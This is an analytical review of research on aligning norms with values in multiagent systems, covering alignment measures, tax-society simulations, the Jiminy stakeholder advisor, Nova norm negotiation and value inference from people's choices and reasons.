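A ban on throwing litter may suit a society's values and still leave the street dirty, because agents ignore it or because nobody takes the litter to a bin. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) therefore define a norm as aligned with a value if the states it leads to are better according to that value. Serramia and colleagues instead score norms by judging the actions they regulate. They describe the approach in *Value alignment* as an exception in a literature that rarely defines mathematically how norms promote values. In both approaches, an action is acceptable if it complies with the chosen norms.

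### From a norm to the states it leads to

Like Bench-Capon and Modgil, Sierra and colleagues model the world as a set of states, with actions causing transitions between them. For an agent $\alpha$ and a value $v$, the preference $Prf^{\alpha}_v(s,s')$ is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much $\alpha$ prefers $s'$ to $s$ with respect to $v$. A norm changes the transitions, so the same action leads to a different state. In their example, receiving a salary normally adds the full amount to a person's money, but under a 20% tax it adds only 80%.

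To measure how well a norm $n$ serves a value, a program follows paths through the changed world and averages the preference over every step. There are usually too many paths to follow them all, so it samples $x$ paths of $l$ steps at random:

$$Algn^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{1}{x\,l}\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{l} Prf^{\alpha}_v\left(s^{p}_{d-1},\, s^{p}_{d}\right)$$

Here $s^{p}_{d}$ is the state that path $p$ has reached after $d$ steps. A positive result means the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative one means it works against it. The relative alignment of two norms is the difference between their results:

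$$RAlgn^{\alpha}_{n_1/n_2,\,v} = Algn^{\alpha}_{n_1,v} - Algn^{\alpha}_{n_2,v}$$

Suppose two people start with no savings, earn 10 and 30 a month, and save everything they have left after tax. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, measure equality between two people by the Gini index of the state they reach, rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

$$Prf_{equality}(s,s') = 1 - 2\cdot\frac{|x'-y'|}{x'+y'}$$

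where $x'$ and $y'$ are the two people's wealth after the step. Four possible norms then compare as follows:

| Norm | Poorer person keeps | Richer person keeps | Alignment with equality | Relative to no tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 30 | 0 | – |
| 20% tax, spent elsewhere | 8 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% tax, shared equally between the two | 12 | 28 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 50% tax on income above 10, spent elsewhere | 10 | 20 | 0.33 | +0.33 |

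The ratio between their savings is the same every month, so a simulation of one month gives the same alignment as a simulation of ten years. The winning tax only takes 10 from the richer person and leaves the poorer one no better off, yet it beats the tax that gives the poorer person 2 more. A designer who wants equality for the sake of the poor would need a different measure, or a second value.

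This measure scores the level of equality after each step, while Sierra and colleagues' measure of equality scores the change in the gap. Adding up these changes along a path cancels out the intermediate gaps, leaving the gap at the start minus the gap at the end. A norm that widens the gap for years before returning it to its original size therefore scores the same as one that keeps the gap steady.

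*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the same definition to a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A norm of always driving slowly scores 0 for safety because the car stays safe, so nothing changes. A norm that allows fast driving when the car is safe scores −0.22. This ranking is sensible, but a norm that kept the car permanently unsafe would also score 0. The calculation also assumes that slow driving always keeps the car safe, although the example gives it only a 90% chance of doing so.

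### One value with four meanings

Sierra and colleagues tested their definition on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both gain 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player nothing. The researchers compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from a gain of 3. They sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds and gave "equality" four different meanings. The table shows the results for a player who always cooperates, against one who acts at random:

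| What the player means by equality | How the norms rank |
|---|---|
| A smaller gap is better | Incremental tax best, the other two tied |
| A smaller gap is better, provided I don't lose by it | All tied |
| A larger gain for me is better, provided the gap doesn't grow | All tied |
| A larger gain for me is better, whatever the gap | No tax best, then flat tax, then incremental tax |

The last meaning amounts to self-interest, so it unsurprisingly reverses the order. The two mixed meanings are closer to what someone might sincerely hold, and under them the choice of tax makes no difference here. If the other player always defects and this one acts at random, the incremental tax does better under both mixed meanings. If both players act at random, no norm has an advantage under any meaning.

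Alignment therefore depends on what the agents do as well as on the norm. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium* fixes the norms and varies the players' strategies. It defines an alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no agent can improve its own alignment by changing only its own strategy. When the value is equality, any two players who cooperate equally often are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are as equal as two who always cooperate, although they earn half as much.

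Random play also hides the incremental tax's main effect, which is to remove the benefit of cooperating. After tax, two cooperators keep 3 each, the same as two defectors, while a player who defects against a cooperator still keeps 4. If both players noticed this and began to defect, they would be no worse off, but the tax would raise nothing.

### Values as goals and norms as settings

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) want agents to do this kind of evaluation themselves. Value engineering is their name for building values into agents in a form the agents can reason with. A goal defines what a value means in a given context. At work, gender equality might mean equal pay and promotion for equal work, while at home it might mean an even split of the chores. An agent can meet a goal to any degree, and each goal has a threshold for how much is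 enough. The threshold is higher for more important values. People set the goals, and the agents work out which norms would meet them, by formal analysis or simulation.

A doctoral thesis with the same title, Montes (2023), *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, turns this into a working method. A function $f_v(s)$ scores each state from −1 to 1 by how well it meets the goal for the value $v$. The alignment of a set of norms $N$ is the expected score of the final state, and the aim is to find the best set:

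$$Algn_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_v(s_{final})\right], \qquad N^{*} = \underset{N}{\arg\max}\; Algn_{N,v}$$

Each norm has adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate, so the search can produce norms that nobody proposed, unlike a method that selects from a fixed list. However, it can only adjust what the designer has made adjustable.

The main test, also published as an article by Montes and Sierra (2022), *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, is a society of 200 agents who start with between 0 and 100 units of wealth. At each step they pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten of them are evaders, who always try not to pay. Four norms govern the process:

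- a tax rate for each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest
- the share of the fund that each fifth gets back
- the chance of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50%
- the fine for evaders who are caught, on top of the tax they owe.

Together the norms have twelve parameters. Montes scored equality as $1 - 2 \times Gini$, using the Gini index of everyone's wealth. Fairness meant that evaders should end up poor, so its score was 1 if all ten evaders finished in the poorest fifth and −1 if none did.

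A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, searches for good parameters. It starts with 100 random sets of norms and tests each in 500 simulated runs of ten steps. To choose a parent, it picks two sets at random and keeps the better one. It then mixes the numbers of two parents to make a new set. The five best sets always carry over into the next generation. The search stops when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations. It therefore finds good sets, but not necessarily the best possible ones.

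### Equality at the evaders' advantage

Montes ran the search for each value alone and then twice for both together, first multiplying the two scores and then raising whichever score was lower.

| Norms chosen to serve | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes or fines) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Both, by the product of the scores | 0.71 | 0.88 |
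| Both, by the lower of the scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms chosen for equality almost eliminate differences in wealth, with a Gini index of about 0.025. But only 36% of evaders end up in the poorest fifth, and in a sample run most evaders became the richest members of the society. No set of norms that Montes found scores above 0.74 on both values. With the thresholds from the 2023 proposal, an agent that required 0.7 on each value could accept either compromise, but one that required 0.8 would have to reject every set in the table.

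The measures of equality and fairness are compatible. If everyone had nearly the same wealth and the evaders had a penny less than the rest, both scores would be close to 1. The obstacle is the available norms, under which at least half of all attempts at evasion succeed, and an evader who escapes keeps the unpaid tax and still gets a share of the fund. A designer who found two values in conflict could look for another kind of norm, such as withholding that share from known evaders, before asking the society to choose between its values.

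The same thought experiment reveals a weakness in the measure of fairness, which depends only on an agent's rank, so an evader a penny poorer than everyone else counts as fully punished. The measure also does not account for what happens to honest agents. The norms chosen for fairness tax the two richest fifths at 72% and 66%, give 42% of the fund to the middle fifth, and give the poorest fifth only 2%. These norms score well because evaders who escape tend to become rich and pay heavily the next time an inspector catches them, while those who are already poor have no way to become richer. But at most ten of the 40 agents in the poorest fifth are evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck there with almost no help, in a society that scores 0.93 for fairness. Montes acknowledges that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents.

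The compromises are odd too. The norms chosen by the product of the scores tax the second-poorest fifth at 79%, the highest rate, and the richest fifth at 59%. Neither measure penalizes this. Someone who saw these rates would probably want to add a rule that richer people should not pay a lower rate than poorer ones, so the search left out part of what they meant by fairness.

To show which norms matter, Montes uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average amount a norm adds to the alignment over all the orders in which the designer could introduce the norms. For equality, tax rates account for 0.50 of the total gain of 0.61. For fairness, tax rates contribute only 0.19. The way the fund is shared out contributes 0.45, about as much as catching evaders (0.46) or fining them (0.42). Sharing out the fund thus hurts evaders about as much as the norms aimed at them do, though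 it also hurts honest agents.

Simulation has an advantage over methods that give each norm a fixed score and add up the scores, because it automatically reflects how norms depend on each other. For example, a fine achieves nothing if nobody catches evaders. Montes also found that, within the set of norms chosen for fairness, adding a norm to some of the others can make the result worse. A designer therefore cannot safely build a good set by adding one beneficial norm at a time.

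### Judging norms by another agent's values

In the tax society, a designer judges the norms from outside. Montes also lets agents judge norms, by their own values and by the values they think another agent holds. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind.

The norms in this part of the thesis are if-then rules with priorities, so that a new rule can override an old one without anyone rewriting the rest. A program turns the rules into a game and predicts how the players will act. It uses the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For an agent judging from the perspective $P$, alignment is then

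$$Algn^{P}_{N,v} = \sum_{z} \mathcal{P}(z)\, f^{P}_{v}(z)$$

where $\mathcal{P}(z)$ is the probability of the outcome $z$ and $f^{P}_{v}(z)$ is its score by the value $v$ as understood from that perspective. Perspectives can be nested, so Alice can also estimate what Bob thinks she thinks.

In Montes's example, Alice and Bob compete for fishing spots, some better than others. Under the default rules they may fight over a spot. Under "first to arrive", whoever wins the race has the right to fish there. Under "first to announce", Alice declares a spot in advance and has the right to it if she goes there. In each cell below, the first number is Alice's own score and the second is her estimate of Bob's:

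| Value | Default | First to arrive | First to announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 / −0.51 | 0.76 / −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 1.00 / −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 / −0.02 | −1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.09 / −0.57 | 0.09 / −0.73 | 3.84 / 0.13 |

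The two perspectives differ partly because Alice thinks Bob understands some values differently. For her, achievement depends on how much she earns, but she believes that for Bob it depends on how much he earns compared with her. Both understand benevolence as the absence of fights and races.

Alice concludes that "first to announce" suits them both, since it has the highest sum from either perspective. This norm favours her because she is the one who gets to announce. Her conclusion depends on Bob caring equally about all five values. If achievement counted double for him, his sums would be −0.48 for the default rules, −0.54 for "first to arrive" and −0.74 for "first to announce", so he would like "first to announce" least. Montes presents the plain sum only as an example and leaves other ways of combining values for later work.

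The scores for equality are not on the same scale either. The Gini index for two people cannot exceed 0.5, so Alice's measure never falls below 0, while the one she attributes to Bob can fall to −1. Part of the difference between the two scores therefore comes from the formulas rather than from disagreement about equality.

The programmer writes Alice's assumptions about Bob into her program, so she does not infer his values by watching him. The example therefore shows how an agent can use an estimate of another agent's values, but not how it could get a good one. Alice's theory of mind covers only what Bob believes and how he understands each value. To predict what he will do, she uses her own view of the payoffs, which represent financial rewards. She can therefore assume that Bob cares about benevolence when he judges the rules, yet predict that he will fish as if he cared only about money.

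### How agents respond to the norms

Unlike the fishers, the agents in the tax society do not adapt to the rules. The same ten agents always evade tax and the other 190 always pay, whatever the tax rates or the fine. An honest agent in the second-poorest fifth, for example, keeps paying 79% of its wealth at every step. Montes left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and expects the best norms to depend on how agents reason and how many reason in each way.

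Taxation also has no drawbacks in this society. Nobody works less or moves away in response, and higher taxes make the society richer because the common fund grows by 5% at every step while private wealth does not. A search will favour norms that benefit from such assumptions. The high tax rates it found are right for these agents, but they are not evidence that similar rates would promote equality or fairness among agents who can change their behaviour.

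Simulations can come closer to real policy. Osman describes one by Aguilera and colleagues in which inequality was higher under policies that experts had classified as discriminating against the poor than under the others. This kind of comparison needs a less accurate model than the tax search does, because the model only has to get the direction of an effect right for policies that people have already proposed. A search over twelve parameters can settle on extreme combinations that nobody has tried and for which the model may be badly wrong.

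A designer could guard against this by running the search with several kinds of agent and several measures of each value, and keeping only the norms that do well in all of them. For instance, the designer could repeat the tax search with agents who start to evade when their rate exceeds 50%, and with a measure of fairness that also counts honest agents in the poorest fifth. Montes did neither and left open how computing time would grow in larger societies.

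Even norms that pass such tests may not suit a society for long. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that any match between norms and values is temporary, because members join and leave and their values change. The designer of the tax society would have to rerun the search after each such change, with new goals if the members now meant something different by fairness.

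## Finding norms that several stakeholders can accept

Before anyone can search for the norms that best serve fairness, somebody has to decide what fairness means and how much it matters. The stakeholders in a single device have often never agreed on these things. For example, if a smart speaker overhears people planning an attack, its owner may want privacy, the law may require a report, and the manufacturer has to consider its liability and reputation.

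*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a component that tells a device what to do in such cases, named Jiminy after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. Jiminy gives each stakeholder its own normative system, builds arguments from the norms, and looks for a set of obligations that do not conflict. An action is acceptable if it fits the obligations Jiminy recommends. Liao and colleagues don't want to settle moral questions by majority vote, or always to put the law above the manufacturer's image, or the user's wishes above regulators' guidelines.

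### Six norms for a smart speaker

The stakeholders write their norms in advance in a shared vocabulary, and they can all read one another's norms. A regulative norm creates an obligation. A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another, such as signing a document counting as making a contract. A permissive norm creates an exception, such as letting a professional break confidentiality when a client is a danger to others.

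Permissions override obligations, since exceptions would otherwise have no effect. Facts and classifications also override obligations, so that an agent never concludes that something is true because it ought to be.

In the main example, the speaker's data point to a danger that could cost many lives. The other facts are that the manufacturer made the speaker, that the speaker collects user data, and that the manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders supply six norms:

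| Source | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the device | Comply with the law |
| Law | The manufacturer does business in Norway | Comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| User | The device collects data | Protect users' privacy |
| User | The device finds a threat | Report it to the authorities |
| Manufacturer | The device finds a threat | Collect data without the user's permission |
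| Manufacturer | The manufacturer is registered in Norway | This counts as doing business in Norway |

The last norm is constitutive and the others are regulative. Jiminy also needs a list of conflicts. In this example, protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law and with collecting data without permission. Collecting data without permission also conflicts with complying with the GDPR. These conflicts run both ways, but two others run only one way. Protecting privacy counts against reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law.

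### How Jiminy detects a dilemma

Two clashing norms do not yet make a moral dilemma, because a permission may remove one of the obligations. Jiminy therefore first works out which arguments can stand together, using the preferred extensions of argumentation theory. Each extension amounts to a position that someone could defend. There is a dilemma if two positions $E_1$ and $E_2$ exist such that

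$$\left(Obl(E_1) \cup Obl(E_2)\right) \cap DV \text{ is inconsistent}$$

where $Obl(E)$ is the set of obligations in a position and $DV$ is the set of decisions the device has to make.

Liao and colleagues distinguish dilemmas from disagreements about the situation, such as one over whether a remark counts as blasphemy. That disagreement can cause a dilemma if only one of the two views calls for alerting the police. Jiminy does not resolve such disagreements for their own sake.

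### Four attempts at agreement

Jiminy looks for agreement in four stages, and can stop at any stage that leaves no dilemma. In the example it needs all four:

| Stage | Positions that remain |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | Comply with the law; protect privacy; collect data without permission |
| Arguments together | Collect data without permission and report the threat; protect privacy |
| Norms together | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report; collect without permission and report; comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
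| Context ranks the stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

Jiminy first considers each stakeholder separately. The user's two norms conflict, and the privacy norm prevails because it counts against the other norm but not vice versa. The law's norms yield only the general duty to comply, because none of them establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway.

Jiminy then combines all the arguments, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's. The manufacturer's argument for collecting data defeats the argument for complying with the law. If it also defeats the argument for privacy, no remaining argument prevents reporting the threat. At this point, neither of the two remaining positions includes complying with the law.

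At the third stage, a single argument can draw on norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that it does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. Neither stakeholder could have built this argument alone. In this example, the new argument makes agreement harder because there are now three positions instead of two.

Combining norms can also settle a conflict. In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. This permission defeats the argument for privacy. They treat it as also defeating the manufacturer's argument, so the only remaining position is to comply with the law and report the threat. This second defeat is hard to justify, because permission to neglect privacy is not a reason against collecting data. Without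 the second defeat, the only remaining position would be to collect the data without permission and report the threat.

Jiminy uses its own norms, which rank the stakeholders according to context, only if all this fails. In the example, the law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. It also outranks the user when there is a threat, but otherwise the user outranks the law. Since the speaker collects data and has found a threat, the law ranks first, and its arguments defeat those for privacy and for collecting data without permission. The speaker should therefore comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat. The duty to report comes from the user's own norm, and it holds because the law's argument defeats the user's argument for privacy.

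Without a threat, the same norms would lead the speaker to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. But the user would then outrank the law, so the argument for complying with the law in general would fail, even though the GDPR is a privacy law. This odd result comes from listing privacy and the law as conflicting. Whoever writes the list of conflicts can influence the outcome as much as whoever ranks the stakeholders.

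For sensitive applications, Liao and colleagues suggest stopping at the first stage that leaves no dilemma, so that Jiminy favours a stakeholder only when necessary. For a self-driving car, Jiminy could keep improving its recommendation until time runs out, since each stage can greatly increase the number of positions to check. If a dilemma survives all four stages, Jiminy can leave the choice to the device or pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of non-conflicting positions.

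### What Jiminy can explain

If the user asks why the speaker reported the conversation instead of protecting their privacy, Jiminy can answer that the data revealed a grave danger and that the user's own norm requires devices to report such dangers. It can add that the duty to comply with the law defeated the argument for privacy, because the law outranks the user when there is a threat. This answer covers both the chosen option and the rejected one, as people usually want from an explanation.

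The explanation does not justify the ranking itself. Liao and colleagues assume that the ranking norms are given and say only that their source depends on the domain. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), which presents an earlier version of Jiminy, attached values to the norms and likewise assumed a ranking of those values. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The family's norms call for telling the parents but not the police, the manufacturer's norms protect its customers' privacy, and the law's norms call for telling the police. The teenager could argue that medical use is not illegal, but an observation that the use was recreational defeats this argument.

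That leaves one position for calling the police and one against, and the choice between them depends on both the ranking of the values and the rule for comparing them. Legality ranks highest, and only the position for calling promotes it. One rule requires the winning position to have, for each value on the other side, a value that ranks at least as high. Under this rule, the home calls the police. Another rule compares only the lowest-ranked value on each side. Both positions promote health, which ranks lowest of all, so under this rule they tie.

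*Building Jiminy Cricket* identifies the origin of the value ranking as an open problem. The 2023 version avoids this problem by ranking stakeholders instead, but someone still has to justify that ranking. It also no longer links norms to values, so Jiminy can show users whose norm prevailed but not which value that norm was meant to protect.

### Negotiating a norm

In *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021), two agents take turns proposing norms until one accepts the other's proposal, one walks away, or time runs out. The framework does not rank the parties.

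Each norm is a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation between two parties, with a condition and an action. An authorisation binds whoever grants it. If a hospital authorises an officer to read a file and the officer then cannot get access, the hospital has broken the norm.

The agents share a vocabulary of roles, actions and values. Each also has a private record of what promotes or demotes each value, with weights for the values that add up to 1. For example, a hospital may prefer written consent for privacy but spoken consent for patient safety, because spoken consent is easier to obtain in an emergency.

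An agent answers an offer by revising it. It can change the parties to the norm, its condition or action, or its type. The score of a revision is

$$S = \sum_{v} s(v), \qquad s(v) =
\begin{cases}
+w_v & \text{if the revision is better for } v\\
-w_v & \text{if it is worse for } v\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}$$

where $w_v$ is the weight of the value $v$. The agent keeps only revisions with a positive score and chains them together, which produces a graph of possible offers. An offer's score is the sum of the scores along the best path to it.

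Suppose a hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3. Narrowing access to patient records from everyone to a government agency is better for privacy and worse for security, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Narrowing access again, to a single officer, scores another 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If the vocabulary also had a role for a department within the agency, there would be three steps and the same restriction would score 1.2. The scores therefore depend partly on how finely someone divides the roles.

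The agent starts with its most preferred offers and concedes as the deadline approaches. (The printed formula is reversed and would make the agent concede most at the start and demand more later.) Among equally good offers, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last proposal. It accepts a proposal that scores at least as high as the offer it was about to make.

In Aydoğan and colleagues' example, a government agency first asks for unrestricted access to patient records. The hospital answers with a prohibition. The agency then asks for access only in cases of national security, and the hospital agrees to the condition but limits access to a single officer. The resulting norm differs from what either side first proposed. By contrast, Jiminy can only choose among obligations that stakeholders have already written down.

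### What the negotiations showed

Aydoğan and colleagues had 16 computer science students play the government agency while a program played the hospital. Each student negotiated once with the Nova agent and once with a simpler agent that conceded one step at a time, regardless of how much time was left. Seven students had the hard goal of getting access without conditions, and the other nine had the easier goal of getting access for one officer in security cases.

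| Measure | Hard goal: Nova | Hard goal: simpler agent | Easier goal: Nova | Easier goal: simpler agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the two parties (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Student's rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Collaboration (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

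The Nova agent did better on every measure, but the differences were statistically significant only for the last three measures, and only with the easier goal. Aydoğan and colleagues attribute the simpler agent's low scores to the three students in each group who failed to reach any agreement with it. If failures were scored as zero, the agreements the simpler agent did reach averaged about 0.5, the same as Nova's. Nova would then have scored higher because it reached agreement more often, not because its agreements were better.

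Every student was also told to face Nova first and the simpler agent second, so some of the difference may come from tiredness or from what students learned in the first round. The experiment covered only two parties and a single norm, and Aydoğan and colleagues leave larger negotiations for future work. *The Jiminy Advisor* contains proofs and worked examples but no test with users, so nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

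### Disclosure, priorities and weak parties

Jiminy requires stakeholders to publish their norms, though in the 2023 version they need not state the values behind them. Publication lets others challenge a biased norm, but it also favours whoever writes last. *Building Jiminy Cricket* gives the example of a user who has seen the norms of the manufacturer and the law before writing their own. Nova agents keep their values and weights private, although each offer reveals something about them. However, Aydoğan and colleagues cite a study in which negotiators who could ask about each other's private objectives reached more beneficial agreements, and they suggest that their agent could disclose the values it prioritises.

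In Jiminy, whoever writes the ranking norms sets the priorities between stakeholders. In Nova, each party weights its own values and nobody ranks the parties. The outcome then depends on bargaining, which tends to favour the side that is better able to wait or do without an agreement.

Liao and colleagues include a safeguard against stakeholders who try to promote themselves. Suppose the law takes priority in life-threatening situations, and one of the law's own norms classifies a situation as life-threatening. The resulting priority cannot then defeat another stakeholder's objection to that classification. But if nobody has written a norm that disputes the classification, it stands and the law takes priority. The safeguard therefore gives little protection to stakeholders who lack the time or expertise to anticipate such cases. Liao and colleagues also mention an off switch that would let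 users disengage Jiminy, which would protect the user but remove the constraints that protect everyone else.

Nova seems to protect weak parties better, because no norm takes effect without their consent. However, Aydoğan and colleagues' agent never uses its right to walk away, and it sets no minimum on what it will accept. Its concessions lead back towards the other side's opening offer, so an opponent who opened with an extreme demand and repeated it could expect to get it by the deadline.

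A right to refuse also helps only those who take part in the negotiation. In the example, the hospital and the government agency negotiate over patients' records without any patients present. The hospital defends privacy because its designer gave privacy a high weight. If the designer had given more weight to the hospital's relations with the government, the hospital could agree to terms that no patient would accept.

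### Leaving the decision to people

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) argue that people should settle conflicts between norms and that the agent should only carry out their decision. In their example, a care robot reminds a patient to take medicine and the patient refuses. Respecting the patient's autonomy means accepting the refusal, but preventing harm may mean persisting.

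One reason given for leaving these decisions to people is that the importance of each moral consideration depends on the others and on the context, so fixed weights can mislead. Another is that robots can notice a conflict and follow a rule, but cannot grasp the wider context or compare the likely consequences of different options. This second reason is weaker now that agents built on language models can do much of this. Accountability is a stronger reason for human decisions, since people can record their reasons, answer for them and revise them.

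Townsend and colleagues ask decision-makers to imagine that they don't know which position they will occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A nurse, for example, would choose a rule knowing that they might turn out to be the patient. Experiments by Weidinger and McKee suggest that people who reason this way are more likely to favour whoever is worst off. This approach protects weak parties more directly than Jiminy's safeguard or Nova's right to refuse.

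The group then writes rules of the form "when A, then B, unless C". For the care robot, Townsend and colleagues give these examples:

- If the medicine is critical and urgent, give it and call for support immediately.
- If it is critical but less urgent, wait two hours before doing so.
- If it is not critical, accept the refusal and count it.
- After ten refusals in a row, call for support and reset the count.

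Turning such rules into code can change them. As worded, the two-hour delay applies when urgency is moderate or low, but in Townsend and colleagues' code it applies only when urgency is low, so a robot with a moderately urgent medicine would act within a minute. The code also makes the robot act within two hours, not after two hours. The people who agreed on the rules would need to check the code as well.

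These rules are only illustrations, because Townsend and colleagues have not yet gathered stakeholders' views. Patients might well object to a robot that gives them medicine they have refused. Whether anyone would hear that objection depends on who takes part, since imagining oneself as the patient is a poor substitute for asking patients. Townsend and colleagues include patients among the stakeholders to consult at one point, but later identify the stakeholders as doctors, nurses and carers.

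Deliberation in advance also cannot cover every case, and Townsend and colleagues accept that a group may miss some exceptions. But it could give Jiminy the justified ranking of stakeholders it lacks, for the conflicts that people can foresee. If that ranking does not resolve a dilemma, Jiminy could refer the choice to a person instead of leaving it to the device. This would work for a vitamin tablet or a course of antibiotics, but a patient who needs an asthma inhaler may not be able to wait for an answer.

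## Learning values and norms from behaviour

People can agree on norms by deliberating, but an agent that serves an individual usually has to infer that person's values from what they say and do. Most of the models described so far take the values, their ordering and the norms as given. Methods that predict a user's privacy choices from similar users' answers do not use values.

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the missing step "value inference". It consists of identifying the values that matter in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining these rankings into a single ranking for the group.

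General lists of values, such as Schwartz's, are too broad for most applications, and experts drew them up without involving the people concerned. People also rank values differently depending on the context, which questionnaires don't capture because they measure values in the abstract.

Combining rankings requires a choice of ethical principle. Suppose ten people give privacy a weight of 0.2 and an eleventh gives it 0.8. A utilitarian principle, which stays as close as possible to the majority, sets the group's weight at 0.2. An egalitarian principle, which minimises the distance to the person furthest away, sets it at 0.5. If the eleventh person exaggerates and reports 1.0, the egalitarian weight rises to 0.6, while the utilitarian weight stays at 0.2. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can distort an egalitarian result. They also suggest computing separate results for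 clusters of like-minded people, because a compromise such as 0.5 may represent nobody.

Liscio and colleagues doubt that software can do all this alone, since people are often unaware of their own priorities. In their example, an agent notices that its user, Amber, seems to differ from everyone else in a public consultation on COVID-19 rules. This could be because the list of values lacks one that matters to her, the agent has misread her behaviour, or the group's ranking is wrong. The agent therefore asks why she supported a particular proposal and shows her which values it found in her arguments. They offer this as a research agenda and have not tested it.

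### When choices and reasons disagree

In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) tested what an agent should do when people's choices and stated reasons suggest different rankings of their values. They used a consultation in which 1,376 people advised the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six options and could explain each choice. Four annotators marked the values mentioned in these explanations, and the researchers used the five most common.

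To estimate a ranking from choices alone, the program gives each value the points of every option it is relevant to. A value is relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option mention it. Suppose a woman gives 70 points to letting inhabitants generate their own energy and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. She explains only the first choice, and mentions only self-determination:

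| Value | Points from choices | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 30 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 30 |
| Leadership | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 70 |

Her choices put self-determination in a tie for last place, although it is the only value she mentioned. The program treats this as an inconsistency. It removes the 70 points that the three values ranked above self-determination got from her first choice, on the assumption that they played no part in it. It then breaks the remaining tie in favour of the value she mentioned. Leadership ends up second, although she never mentioned it, because the program only corrects values that ranked above the one she gave as a reason.

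Siebert and colleagues trust people's reasons more than their choices because they accept the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". Someone who values privacy, for instance, will treat it as a reason when deciding what to post online, even if another consideration sometimes outweighs it. A person who never considers privacy in such decisions probably does not value it.

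Two evaluators read a sample of participants' choices and stated reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The program that combined choices and reasons matched their shared judgements 3.31 times as often as the program that used choices alone. However, the choices-only program was a weak baseline because it ranked cost-effectiveness, which is relevant to all six options, first or joint first for everybody. Using reasons alone also worked well, which suggests that the choices added little.

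The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both made, and the figure of 3.31 comes from those 122. If two informed readers disagree more than half the time about what someone values, an agent has no clear standard to meet. Siebert and colleagues suggest asking the participants themselves in future, which would also help to reveal reasons that people gave only because they sounded good.

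### Why one action fits many motives

Norms make the problem harder, because people often do things their own values would not lead them to choose. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) examines this in the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything.

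The proposer in the study is a simulated person whose demand $d$ is a weighted mix of two others:

$$d = \lambda\, d_{values} + (1-\lambda)\, d_{norm}$$

Here $d_{values}$ is what the person would demand by their own values. It ranges from 500 for someone who cares mainly about fairness to 1,000 for someone who cares mainly about wealth. The norm $d_{norm}$ is the demand that others seem to expect, which the proposer takes to be halfway between the highest demand that responders have accepted and the lowest they have rejected. The weight $\lambda$ measures how much the person follows their own values instead of the norm. (As printed, the formula for $d_{values}$ would make everyone demand the whole sum. The range of preferences given in the study fits a corrected version, in which moving away from an equal split counts against fairness.)

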